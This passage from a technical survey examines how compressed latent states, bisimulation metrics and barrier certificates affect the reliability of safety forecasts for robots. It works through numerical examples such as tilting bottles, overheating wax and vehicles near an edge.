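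Subramanian and colleagues mention a tighter version that replaces the distance term with the largest error in the average of $\hat V$ itself. Mistakes about variables that don't affect the risk, such as the vehicle's paint, don't increase this error. However, $\hat V$ depends on the plan, so an engineer has to calculate the error separately for each plan.

### The bottle's error

With the latent state "spilled or not", $\hat r$ for a tilt must be the same after a heavy reading, when the risk is 0.72, and after a light one, when it is 0.18. The larger of the two errors is smallest when $\hat r$ is 0.45, which is off by 0.27 in both cases. Training therefore cannot reduce $\varepsilon$ for a tilt below 0.27 with this encoder.

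The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ increases toward 0.45 with more weighings, because the risk approaches 0.9 after a long run of heavy readings and 0 after a long run of light ones.

The error also affects repeated tilts. A model that gives every tilt from "not spilled" a risk of 0.45 predicts a spill within five tilts with probability $1 - 0.55^5$, or about 0.95. For a bottle that nobody has weighed, the true probability is just under 0.5, because half the bottles are empty and will never spill. The model's forecast for the first tilt of such a bottle is correct, but its later forecasts are too high because the latent state doesn't include the evidence from earlier tilts that produced no spill.

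### When the reward leaves out the danger

The first condition involves a reward, and the second only requires the latent state to predict its own next value. An encoder can therefore satisfy both conditions perfectly for a robot's task and still be useless for predicting safety violations.

Subramanian and colleagues describe a system whose state has two parts. The reward depends only on the first part, which evolves independently of the second, so the first part is an information state by itself. Suppose a robot earns reward for moving its arm to a target while a pan of wax heats up nearby. The arm's position is enough to predict the reward and the next position, so $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$. But if the wax is certain to overheat after one history and certain not to after another with the same arm position, any probability of overheating predicted from the arm's position alone is wrong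 by at least 0.5 for one of them.

Requiring the latent state to predict observations would help if the robot had an infrared camera, because the latent state would have to include information about temperature. It wouldn't necessarily help with an ordinary camera, because if hot and cold wax look the same, the latent state can predict every image without keeping the information in the history about how long the hotplate has been on. Subramanian and colleagues note that predictive state representations have the same limitation, since they are sufficient for predicting observations but not necessarily rewards.

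Adding a penalty for violations to the task reward isn't a complete solution, because gains and penalties can cancel out. Suppose a robot may tilt each bottle once. It earns 1.8 points for tilting a filled bottle, which spills with probability 0.9, and loses 2 points if liquid spills. The expected reward for tilting a filled bottle is therefore $1.8 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0$. Tilting an empty bottle also earns 0 points, so a latent state that never changes can predict the expected reward perfectly without any information about the risk of a spill.

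The reward in the violation bound avoids this problem because it includes only the first violation. Each safety predicate needs its own reward model and $\varepsilon$, but a single latent state can work for all of them if it meets the conditions for each.

### Errors that an average can hide

The proof needs $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to bound the errors for every history and action that could occur, but training usually measures average errors. Subramanian and colleagues propose fitting the encoder and models by minimising $\lambda\varepsilon^2 + (1-\lambda)\delta^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two errors. The training program has to estimate both errors from the histories in its data.

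Suppose 1 in 1,000 recorded steps is a tilt after a heavy reading. The model predicts a risk of 0 for this dangerous tilt instead of 0.72, and makes no other errors. Its average error is only 0.00072, lower than the 0.001 in the earlier calculation, but its $\varepsilon$ is 0.72.

Average errors are still useful if the robot will keep using the policy that produced the data. The second part of the proof averages over the histories this policy produces, so average one-step errors bound the average forecast error. Filtering is harder because it requires evaluating proposed actions that the recorded policy may have avoided.

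Sometimes one can prove a bound for every history instead of estimating an average. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) replaces the exact belief with one of finitely many information states. For every history and action, it proves a bound on the total variation error in the predicted next state, proportional to a tolerance that describes how closely the finite states approximate the belief. It then uses the theorem of Subramanian and colleagues to bound the resulting loss in value. The safety bound needs this sort of evidence, but it is much harder to obtain for a neural network trained on images.

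### Agent states

Many reinforcement-learning agents use a state that nobody has shown to be an information state. Sinha and Mahajan use the term *agent state* for any summary that the agent can update, without a model of the world, from the summary's previous value, the agent's latest action and the new observation. Examples include a window of the last three images and the internal state of a recurrent network.

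An agent state can be easy to update and still be insufficient. For example, once a scale reading drops out of a three-image window, $\varepsilon$ for a tilt is again at least 0.27. A recurrent network could keep the reading for longer, but its structure doesn't guarantee that it will.

Q-learning is a common method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, show what a form of this method learns when it uses an agent state. The "regularized" part refers to an extra term in training, often used to encourage exploration. Under mild conditions, the estimates settle on the solution of a simplified model in which the expected reward is

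$$r_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s r(s,a)\,\zeta_\mu(s \mid z).$$

Here $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ is the long-run share of visits to agent state $z$ in which the true state is $s$, when the agent collects data with policy $\mu$. If the policy changes, these shares can change too, and so can the learned reward.

In the bottle example, the learned risk of a tilt therefore depends on how the robot behaved during data collection. Suppose the robot never weighs the bottle and sees only whether it has spilled. At each step it chooses at random between tilting the bottle and fetching a new one, except that it always fetches a new one after a spill. Filled bottles usually spill at the first tilt, while empty ones stay in use and are tilted many times.

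| Chance of tilting at each step | Share of recorded tilts that spill |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | About 0.45 |
| 0.5 | About 0.31 |
| 0.9 | About 0.09 |

The operator in the earlier example biased the spill rate by using scale readings that the encoder dropped. This robot uses only its agent state, so no dropped information affects its choices, but the learned risk still depends on its policy. After training with a 0.9 chance of tilting, the model would estimate a risk of about 0.09 for a new bottle, when the true risk of its first tilt is 0.45. Training longer with the same policy would only bring the estimate closer to 0.09.

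Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent state and the model it leads to can be treated as an approximate information state with some $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The performance bound therefore applies to any agent state, although it may be too large to be useful. They suggest reducing the errors by training a recurrent network to predict rewards and its own next state in addition to its usual task. In grid-world tests, this significantly improved Q-learning in the larger and more complicated environments. The tests measured reward, so they don't show that the errors were small enough for a safety forecast.

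### When the tolerated risk is very small

If the forecast probability of a violation is zero and the error bound is 0.199, the true probability could still be almost one in five. A robot that breaks something that often is useless in most workplaces. The errors at each step have to be much smaller than the risk tolerated for the whole plan.

| Tolerated risk over 100 steps | Largest $\varepsilon = \delta$ if the forecast is 0 | Trials without a violation needed to check one action |
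|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 0.0005 | About 6,000 |
| 0.01 | About 0.00005 | About 60,000 |
| 0.001 | About 0.000005 | About 600,000 |

The last column gives the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence that the risk of one action in one latent state is below the limit in the middle column. This number is based on the fact that an event with a small probability $p$ has about a 5 per cent chance of not occurring in $3/p$ independent trials. Even that many trials show only the average risk for the histories that share the latent state, and they don't check the predictions of the next latent state.

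A shorter horizon reduces the total. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.001$, the bound is only 0.019 over ten steps, but it doesn't cover violations after the tenth step.

The bound can be pessimistic because errors in different directions may cancel, and many errors in the predicted latent state don't affect the risk. A large bound therefore doesn't show that a forecast is bad, but an engineer who wants a guarantee can't assume that the errors will cancel.

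### Possible states instead of probabilities

For some decisions, it is enough to know whether a violation is possible. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, develop a version of the theory that assumes each disturbance lies within a known range but assigns no probabilities to the values in that range. The robot tries to minimise the worst possible cost. They argue that an expected cost is inadequate for many safety-critical systems because these need a guarantee for each run.

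The set of states still possible given the history replaces the belief state. An information state must give the same worst-case cost for the next step, and the same set of possible next information states, as the history does.

This changes the result for the opaque bottle. The scale can give either reading whether the bottle is filled or empty, and a filled bottle might not spill when tilted, so every history without a spill leaves both "filled" and "empty" possible. The latent state "spilled or not" is now an exact information state, even though its $\varepsilon$ for probabilities was at least 0.27. But with this latent state, the robot rejects every tilt, including tilts of bottles that have given ten light readings in a row.

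Sets are more useful when the sensors have firm error limits. If a thermometer is never wrong by more than 2 °C and reads 60 °C, the wax is between 58 and 62 °C. Suppose a second reading, taken before the temperature can change, is 63 °C. The wax is then also between 61 and 65 °C, so its temperature must be between 61 and 62 °C. A latent state that keeps only the latest reading loses the upper limit of 62 °C.

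With an approximate information state, the predicted worst-case cost may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, and the predicted set of possible next latent states by up to $\delta$. Dave and colleagues measure the second error with the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If the possible temperatures run from 60 to 64 °C and the model predicts 60 to 65 °C, the distance is 1 °C. Similar latent states must also lead to similar sets of next states.

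The theory assumes that the cost changes smoothly with the disturbances and actions. A yes-or-no predicate on a continuous temperature doesn't, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit. We can use the temperature itself as the cost and check whether its worst-case maximum stays below 72 °C. The error in that maximum is at most

$$\alpha_t = \max\big(\varepsilon_t,\ \alpha_{t+1} + L_{t+1}\,\delta_t\big),$$

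where $\alpha$ is zero after the last step and $L_{t+1}$ describes how strongly the model's worst-case forecast responds to a change in the latent state.

If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ °C, $\delta = 0.1$ °C and $L = 1$, the bound over ten steps is $0.5 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.4$ °C. If the model's worst-case maximum is 70 °C, the true one is at most 71.4 °C, so the plan is safe. The error in the cost counts only once because the result depends on the highest temperature, not on a sum. Errors in the predicted sets still accumulate, which is why Dave and colleagues recommend reducing $\delta$ before $\varepsilon$. Over 100 steps, the bound grows to 10.4 °C. The bound can grow much faster if the system magnifies differences. If each step increases them by 10 per cent, $L$ can increase by a factor of about 117 over 50 steps.

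Related work covers other costs and horizons. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) uses a cost that applies only at the end of a run. Such a cost can capture a spill, which is still there at the end, but not a pan that overheats and cools down before the run ends. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives error bounds for runs without a fixed end.

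Sets are a good choice when nobody knows the probabilities, when an opponent may choose the disturbances, or when a single violation would be unacceptable. They require reliable limits on the disturbances, and the guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds those limits. Probabilities are more useful when almost anything is possible but some outcomes are very unlikely. For example, a robot that rejects every action that could conceivably lead to an accident may be unable to do any work.

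Learning the sets from data brings back the problem of rare events. Dave and colleagues group recorded steps that share the same history and action, then collect the observations that followed and the highest cost. They train a recurrent encoder to predict both. But these sets omit any possible outcome that never happened in the data. If a tilt spills with probability 0.01, there is about a 37 per cent chance that 100 recorded tilts include no spill, and the model would then learn that a spill is impossible. Engineers therefore need to set the limits from physics or the hardware's specifications, and can use the recordings to check whether those limits are too narrow.

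## Bisimulation and bisimulation metrics with safety labels

Engineers can use the conditions for an information state to test an existing compression. Bisimulation instead determines from the system which states a compression may merge. Its graded version, the bisimulation metric, measures how close two states are to behaving alike, and many researchers now use it to train encoders. The metric has some awkward properties when violations are rare.

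### Which states can share a latent state

Label each true state with its value of the safety predicate $c$, then divide the states into classes. The division is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class satisfy

$$c(s) = c(t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(C \mid s, a) = P(C \mid t, a)$$

for every action $a$ and every class $C$. Here $P(C \mid s,a)$ is the total probability that the next state is in $C$. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class.

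Larsen and Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in 1991. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it in 2003 to decision processes, with rewards in place of labels. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent model and shows that solving it also solves the original problem. The partition refinement that reduced the model of the vehicle near an edge from 13 states to seven classes is an algorithm of this kind, and those classes are the coarsest bisimulation for the label "fallen".

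Merging bisimilar states preserves the probability of a violation, and the proof takes one step at a time. Suppose that for some plan, all states in a class have the same probability $V_{k-1}(C)$ of a violation within $k-1$ steps. For a state $s$ that is safe now, the probability of a violation within $k$ steps is then

$$\sum_C P(C \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(C).$$

A bisimilar state $t$ has the same $P(C \mid t,a)$, so the sum is the same. The argument also works if the plan reacts to events, as long as it uses only the classes visited so far.

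A controller that observes more than a state's bisimulation class may treat bisimilar states differently. For example, it could stop red vehicles and drive blue ones over the edge. But for any way of driving a red vehicle, there is an equally risky way of driving a blue one with the same position and brakes, and vice versa. The lowest and highest achievable risks are therefore the same for both vehicles.

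### Formulas about risks at later states

Bisimilar states have the same probabilities of violations and satisfy the same formulas of branching-time probabilistic logics. These formulas can nest one probability statement inside another, as in "with probability at least 0.5, the next state is one from which a fall is certain".

For example, suppose two vehicles each have a 0.5 chance of falling at step 2, whatever they do. The first vehicle's bolt either breaks or holds at step 1. If it breaks, the vehicle will fall at step 2, and if it holds, the vehicle will never fall. The second vehicle's bolt breaks or holds only at step 2. Every fixed plan gives both vehicles the same probability of a violation at each time, but the formula is true only for the first. A filter that inspects the vehicles after step 1 could determine whether the first will fall, but not whether the second will.

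*Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) uses an example with this structure. It proves that bisimilar states give the same probabilities for sequences of labels under every fixed list of actions, and that the converse is false. It also shows that exactly bisimulation results from grouping the states by label, splitting the groups whose members give different probabilities for sequences of groups, and repeating the splitting until nothing changes.

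Deng and Feng, in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, give an elementary proof that two states of a finite system are bisimilar exactly when they pass every test with the same probability. These tests are experiments that can copy the system partway through and try something different on each copy, which a predictive state representation's tests can't do. Copying isn't possible with a physical system such as a half-tilted bottle, but a simulator can save its state and run from it twice.

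### Bisimulation between beliefs

Bisimulation on true states can merge states that a robot with limited sensors needs to distinguish. If "spilled" is the only label, a full bottle next to a working scale is bisimilar to a full bottle next to a broken scale, because the scale doesn't affect the liquid. Merging them is fine for a controller that can see inside the bottle, but a robot that can't needs a working scale to tell how full the bottle is.

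The solution is to compare beliefs or histories instead, each labeled with the probability that the predicate holds. The two robots from the scale example face the same risk under every fixed plan, but weighing their bottles leads them to beliefs with different risks, so their starting beliefs aren't bisimilar. Bisimulation therefore separates two histories that open-loop forecasts of the predicate would merge.

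Castro and colleagues define two versions of bisimulation for beliefs. Both require two bisimilar beliefs to have the same probability of each reward and each observation after every action. Weak belief bisimulation also requires them to have the same probability of reaching each class of beliefs. Strong belief bisimulation requires that the same action and observation lead from the two beliefs to strongly bisimilar beliefs.

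Suppose two machines each have a warning lamp that turns red or green with equal probability. Red on machine A, or green on machine B, means the next step will cause an accident unless the operator stops the machine. The weak version treats the machines as equivalent because each colour has probability 0.5 and so does each level of danger. But the policy "stop when the lamp is red" leads to no accidents on machine A and a 0.5 chance of one on machine B. The strong version distinguishes the machines because the same colour signals a different risk on each.

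The weak version is enough for a policy that uses only the class of its current belief, but a policy that reacts directly to observations requires the strong version. Castro and colleagues prove that two beliefs are strongly bisimilar exactly when they give the same joint probabilities of rewards and observations for every fixed sequence of actions. Open-loop predictions can therefore distinguish beliefs as finely as strong bisimulation does, but only if they include the observations as well as the predicate.

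If an encoder produces an information state, with the safety label as the reward, then any two histories with the same latent state have the same expected label and the same probabilities for the next latent state. Sharing a latent state is therefore a bisimulation between histories, in the weak sense. Conversely, an encoder that maps each history to its class in such a bisimulation produces an information state.

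Bisimulation is a relation between states or histories and needs no encoder, whereas being an information state is a property of a particular compression. An encoder that keeps a vehicle's paint color along with its position and brake condition still produces an information state, even though it assigns different latent states to bisimilar vehicles that differ only in paint. An engineer can check whether her encoder meets the information-state conditions, and use bisimulation to find out how much more it could leave out.

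### From a relation to a distance

Exact bisimulation is too strict for measured probabilities. Two brakes that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.1001 are not bisimilar, although no engineer would care about the difference. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance between 0 and 1. With the safety predicate as the reward and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, it is

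$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[(1-\gamma)\,|c(s)-c(t)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares the present labels, and the second compares the distributions of the next state. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. We can think of each distribution as a set of piles of sand, one on each state, with the size of each pile given by its probability. Moving a grain from state $u$ to state $v$ costs $d(u,v)$, and $W_d$ is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one set of piles into the other:

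$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_\omega \sum_{u,v} \omega(u,v)\, d(u,v).$$

Here $\omega(u,v)$ is the amount moved from $u$ to $v$. The amounts leaving each state $u$ must add up to $P(u)$, and those arriving at each state $v$ must add up to $Q(v)$.

We can also read the definition as a game in which one player picks the action that best exposes a difference between the states and the other player pairs up their next states to hide it. In a related result, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) constructs a robust decision process, one with uncertain transition probabilities, whose worst-case value equals the distance.

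Since $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, the distance is a fixed point. To find it, we start with a distance of zero between all states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The resulting distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

Suppose a vehicle is in the last cell before an edge. When it stops, it slides over the edge with probability 0.3 if its brakes are worn and 0.1 if they are new. The action "go" makes it fall in either case, and a fallen vehicle stays fallen. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

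| Iteration | Worn brakes and fallen | New brakes and fallen | Worn and new brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.181 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.247 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.300 | 0.072 |
| Limit | 0.270 | 0.526 | 0.256 |

The first iteration separates only states with different labels, so the distance between "worn" and "new" is still 0. In the second, "stop" leads to "fallen" with probability 0.3 for worn brakes and 0.1 for new ones. The optimal transport plan leaves 0.1 on "fallen", moves 0.7 from "worn" to "new" over a distance of 0, and moves the remaining 0.2 from "fallen" to "new" over a distance of 0.1. The total is 0.02, and multiplying by $\gamma$ gives 0.018.

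The limit of 0.256 is the difference between two probabilities of falling. Discounting by 0.9 is like assuming that the run has a 0.1 chance of ending before each step. If a vehicle keeps stopping, the probability that it falls before such a run ends is 0.730 with worn brakes and 0.474 with new ones.

Ferns and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If $V(s)$ is the best achievable discounted total reward from $s$, then

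$$(1-\gamma)\,|V(s) - V(t)| \le d(s,t).$$

The same argument works for any fixed list of actions. If violations are permanent, the left-hand side is the difference in the probability that a violation occurs before the run ends.

The bound shows how closely states must resemble each other before an engineer can merge them. Suppose she merges each of several reference states with all the states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Ferns and colleagues' simplest bound implies that this changes the best achievable probability by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon$ must be no more than 0.00005. They also derive a tighter bound, which followed the shape of the true error in a small grid world but became looser as the discount factor approached 1.

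### When a small risk never ends

Now compare a state in which a permanent violation happens with probability 0.001 at each step with a state in which it never happens. One leads to a violation eventually with probability 1, and the other never does. Call their distance $x$. With probability 0.001, the risky state moves to a violation, which is at distance 1 from permanent safety. Otherwise, the distance stays $x$. So

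$$x = \gamma\,(0.001 + 0.999\,x), \qquad x = \frac{0.001\,\gamma}{1 - 0.999\,\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ the distance is only about 0.09.

| Discount factor | Average run, in steps | Distance | Iterations for an accuracy of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 10 | 0.009 | 44 |
| 0.99 | About 100 | 0.09 | 459 |
| 0.999 | About 1,000 | 0.50 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | About 10,000 | 0.91 | 46,050 |

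The metric is correct for a run of about 100 steps, which is what a discount factor of 0.99 describes, and the risky state has roughly a 9 per cent chance of a violation in that time. But engineers often choose the discount factor to make training stable, and it also determines how much weight the metric gives to later violations. An encoder that merges states less than 0.1 apart would merge these two, even if the robot will work for a year.

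Some papers, including *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), leave out the factor $1-\gamma$. Without this factor, the distance in the example is about 9 instead of 0.09, but the largest possible distance is 100 instead of 1, so the states are no easier to tell apart.

The weight $1-\gamma$ also makes the distance small between states that differ only in their present label. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a vehicle in the last cell with failed brakes is only 0.01 away from a fallen one. An encoder that reproduces the metric well places the two very close together, which makes it hard for a classifier to tell them apart.

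We could try to remove the discount. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) study a distance that is 1 if the labels differ and otherwise equals the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions. It applies to systems without actions, such as a robot with a fixed policy. The distance between two states is the lowest probability, over all ways of pairing their runs, that the paired runs ever show different labels. It is also the largest difference between the two states' values under any formula of the quantitative mu-calculus, a rich logic. One such formula gives the probability of ever reaching a violation, so the two states in the example are now at distance 1.

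Without a discount, however, the equation can have many solutions. For two different states that each stay safe forever, it reduces to $d = d$, which any number satisfies. Fatmi and colleagues therefore define the distance as the smallest solution, which is 0 for these states.

A more serious problem is that the undiscounted distance can jump. Two states are at distance 0 if the risk per step is exactly 0 in both, but at distance 1 if one of them has any positive risk, however small. Nobody can tell a risk of 0 from a risk of one in a billion by watching a robot for a week, so the distance between two apparently safe states depends on a difference that can't be detected from the data. Fatmi and colleagues find the same effect with two coins tossed forever, one fair and one very slightly biased. It would also occur with the motor that has random current spikes. A motor with a 0.1 chance of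 a spike at each step and one with a 0.1001 chance are at distance 1, although no safety engineer would treat them differently.

Their remedy is a stricter relation called robust bisimilarity, which requires that the two runs can be paired so that they are certain to reach the same state eventually. Suppose a red and a blue vehicle are both in the last cell with failed brakes. Both end up in the single "fallen" state, so they are robustly bisimilar. If their brakes work and they keep stopping, they are bisimilar but not robustly so, because they stay in two different states forever. A tiny error in the model of one vehicle's brakes could then change their distance from 0 to 1.

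In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026), Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues prove that the distance between two bisimilar states stays small under every small enough change in the probabilities if and only if the states are robustly bisimilar. They extend the result to states that aren't bisimilar, and give a polynomial-time algorithm that identifies the pairs whose distance can jump. In one of their examples, two pairs of states each have a distance of 0.05. After a small change to the model, the distance grows in proportion to the change for one pair and jumps to 1 for the other.

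A limited horizon is often more practical. *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics* (2016) describes distances that look only $k$ steps ahead and converge to the full metric as $k$ grows. Over 100 steps without a discount, the state with a risk of 0.001 per step and the safe one are about 0.095 apart. This distance doesn't jump when the probabilities change slightly. The engineer can set $k$ to the length of the robot's shift, but the distance then doesn't cover the risk over the whole year.

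### Distances for a single policy

The metric of Ferns and colleagues takes the largest difference over all actions, which is what a safety filter needs. It is also expensive to compute, since every pair of states and every action requires its own transport problem. Most learned encoders use a cheaper version that Castro proposed in 2020. As *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) explains, this version compares states only under one fixed policy $\pi$. With the safety label as the reward and the same weights as before, it is

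$$d^\pi(s,t) = (1-\gamma)\,|c(s)-c(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big),$$

where $P^\pi$ averages over the actions that the policy might choose.

If the policy always holds the bottle upright, a full bottle and an empty one are at distance 0, because neither ever spills. They behave differently only when somebody tilts them, because then the full one spills.

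Averaging over a policy's actions can hide dangers even if the policy tries every action. Suppose a robot can reach two forks. The left branch leads over a cliff at the first fork, the right branch does at the second, and the other branches are safe. If the robot chooses left or right at random, it falls with probability 0.5 at either fork, so the on-policy distance between the forks is 0. If an encoder merges them, the best forecast of the risk of turning left is 0.5, when the true risk is 1 at the first fork and 0 at the second. A distance that takes the maximum over actions would be large for these two forks.

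For a filter, an on-policy distance therefore has the same weakness as recordings of a single operator.

### Encoders trained with the metric

Zhang and colleagues' Deep Bisimulation for Control (2021) made the metric a training target for neural networks. The encoder $\phi$ turns images into latent states, and training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert \phi(s_i) - \phi(s_j) \rVert - d^\pi(s_i, s_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

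over pairs of recorded states. Ordinary distance between latent states should thus come to match the bisimulation distance. Images that differ only in their background should end up close together, since the background affects neither the reward nor what happens next.

According to *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), Chen and Pan (2022) later developed related metrics designed to be robust, and Kemertas and Jepson (2022) built the bisimulation metric into a method for improving policies. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trains the encoder to predict the dynamics instead of computing the Wasserstein term, and argues that this loss is a practical substitute. It also derives a bound on the error in predicted values, but the bound depends on the latent distances approximating the metric, which the losses encourage but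 don't guarantee.

Safety labels make such training harder because they are nearly always the same, and the label term is zero for any pair of states with the same label. If 1 recorded state in 1,000 is unsafe, two states chosen at random have different labels about 0.2 per cent of the time, and a batch of 200 random pairs contains no such pair about two times in three. The information also has to spread backwards from the violation, so an encoder that never learns to separate "fallen" from "safe" has no basis for separating the states that lead to them. In the worked example, the difference between worn and new brakes appeared only in the second iteration.

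Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, left out the reward altogether. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting future latent states instead of future images. The team started with DINO-WM and added a small encoder that reduces each of the 196 patches in an image from 384 numbers to 32. Training compares pairs of recorded states $w$ and $w'$ in this smaller latent space and tries to make

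$$\lVert w - w' \rVert \approx \gamma\, \lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert,$$

where $T$ is the learned dynamics model. The actions $a$ and $a'$ come from separate recordings and need not be the same, so the loss doesn't compare what two states do under one action.

The team tested the model by changing the background or adding moving coloured dots, neither of which affected the task. Each test used 50 pairs of start and goal positions. The table shows the success rate with the original background and the average relative change over five altered versions.

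| Task and model | Original success rate | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% lower |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% lower |
| PointMaze, with the bisimulation encoder | 78% | 3.1% higher |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% lower |
| PushT, with the bisimulation encoder | 36% | 7.8% lower |

In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze, the 3.1 per cent improvement is about one extra success in 50. In PushT, where the models trained on only 1,000 samples, the new encoder did worse with the original background but better on average with the altered ones. These are good results for robustness, and the latent state is less than a tenth of the original size.

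It is less clear that they are results about bisimulation. Without a reward or label, the definition becomes $d = \gamma W_d$. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states. No Wasserstein distance can exceed $D$, so $D \le \gamma D$, which is possible only if $D = 0$. The exact metric without rewards therefore makes all states equivalent. Toso and colleagues recognise that their loss has this trivial solution, and prevent it with an extra term that forces the latent states to spread out. The term excludes the direction in which the latent states vary most, because in these image encoders that direction mostly reflects the background. The term strongly affects which differences between states are preserved, but it contains no information about safety.

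The same problem affects the paper's theorem, which bounds the difference in planning cost between two states by their distance times the planning horizon. The theorem assumes that latent distances match the metric to within some error, and its proof also requires that error to be no larger than the metric. Since the metric is zero everywhere, only an encoder that maps every image to the same point meets both conditions.

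Toso and colleagues also tracked the loss of a reward predictor to justify dropping the reward. The loss fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, so they concluded that rewards added little in the navigation task. When safety violations are rare, the same curve could be misleading, because a predictor that always outputs "safe" also has a loss close to zero.

None of the tests included a safety condition, and an encoder can do well on them by discarding information needed to predict a violation. Suppose the coloured dots were people, and the rule was to stay a metre away from them. If the people don't affect how the ball moves, training without the safety label favours an encoder that discards them, just as it did with the dots.

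## What missing information does to a safety guarantee

An encoder can support a safety guarantee even if it discards information that a forecast needs. A forecast is wrong if it labels a safe state unsafe or an unsafe state safe, but only the second error breaks a guarantee. Suppose a camera can't show how hot a pan is, but a cut-out switch on the hotplate stops the pan from ever passing 70 °C. The pan is certain to stay below its limit of 72 °C, even though the latent state doesn't contain its temperature. Without the switch, the same latent state wouldn't be enough to guarantee this.

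### Fibers and certificates

Work on guarantees usually treats the encoder as a fixed function of the true state, $z = E(s)$, with the sensors included in $E$. The fiber of a latent state $z$ is the set of all true states that $E$ maps to $z$. If the latent state contains only a vehicle's distance from an edge, rounded to the nearest metre, the fiber of "3 metres" contains every state in which the vehicle is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres from the edge, whatever its speed or colour.

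A yes-or-no predicate doesn't show how close a state is to a violation. Control engineers therefore use a safety score $h(s)$, which is negative when the state is unsafe and zero or more when it is safe. For the vehicle, $h$ could be the distance to the edge. A certificate is a function $\phi$ of the latent state that never overstates this score:

$$\phi(E(s)) \le h(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ that the system can reach.}$$

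If $\phi(z)$ is zero or more, every reachable state in the fiber is safe. Since $\phi$ has only one value for the whole fiber, it can't be higher than the lowest score in the fiber, which is 2.5 for the fiber of "3 metres". The cut-out switch helps by making the hot states in the pan's fiber unreachable.

### A margin for errors in the latent model

A certificate describes the present state. To keep the system safe later, a controller must also stop $\phi$ from falling below zero, and engineers can ensure this with a barrier function. The latent model and controller must together satisfy

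$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} \ge -k\,\phi$$

for some positive rate $k$. The closer $\phi$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses zero.

The real latent state doesn't move exactly as the model predicts. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out what this costs. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference, over all relevant true states, between the real velocity of the latent state and the velocity that the model predicts. If the slope of $\phi$ is at most $L$, this difference can make $\phi$ fall faster by at most $L\eta$:

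$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi(E(s)) \ge -k\,\phi(E(s)) - L\eta.$$

When $\phi$ reaches $-L\eta/k$, the right-hand side is zero, so $\phi$ can't fall further. An engineer who wants to keep $\phi$ above zero therefore has to add a safety margin of $L\eta/k$.

In one of the paper's examples, a controlled car must stay at least 4.5 units away from another car. Six numbers describe the positions and headings of both cars. The latent state has only three numbers, two for the position of one car relative to the other and one for the controlled car's heading. An unmodelled disturbance can change the controlled car's velocity by up to 1. With $L = 1$ and $k = 2$, this gives a margin of 0.5, so a barrier that keeps the cars at least 5 units apart in the latent model guarantees at least 4.5 units under the disturbance. In simulation, the car kept this distance even though the disturbance always pushed it towards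 the other car.

This encoder discards half of the numbers without harming the guarantee, because all states in a fiber have the same distance between the cars. In general, the second condition of the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues is that the encoder maps no unsafe state to a latent value that the barrier allows, including values within the margin. The barrier must therefore exclude a whole fiber if even one state in it is unsafe.

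*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) also uses a margin, in this case to transfer a barrier from a simplified system to a more complex one. It requires a function that measures how far the two systems have drifted apart, and makes the margin large enough to cover that drift.

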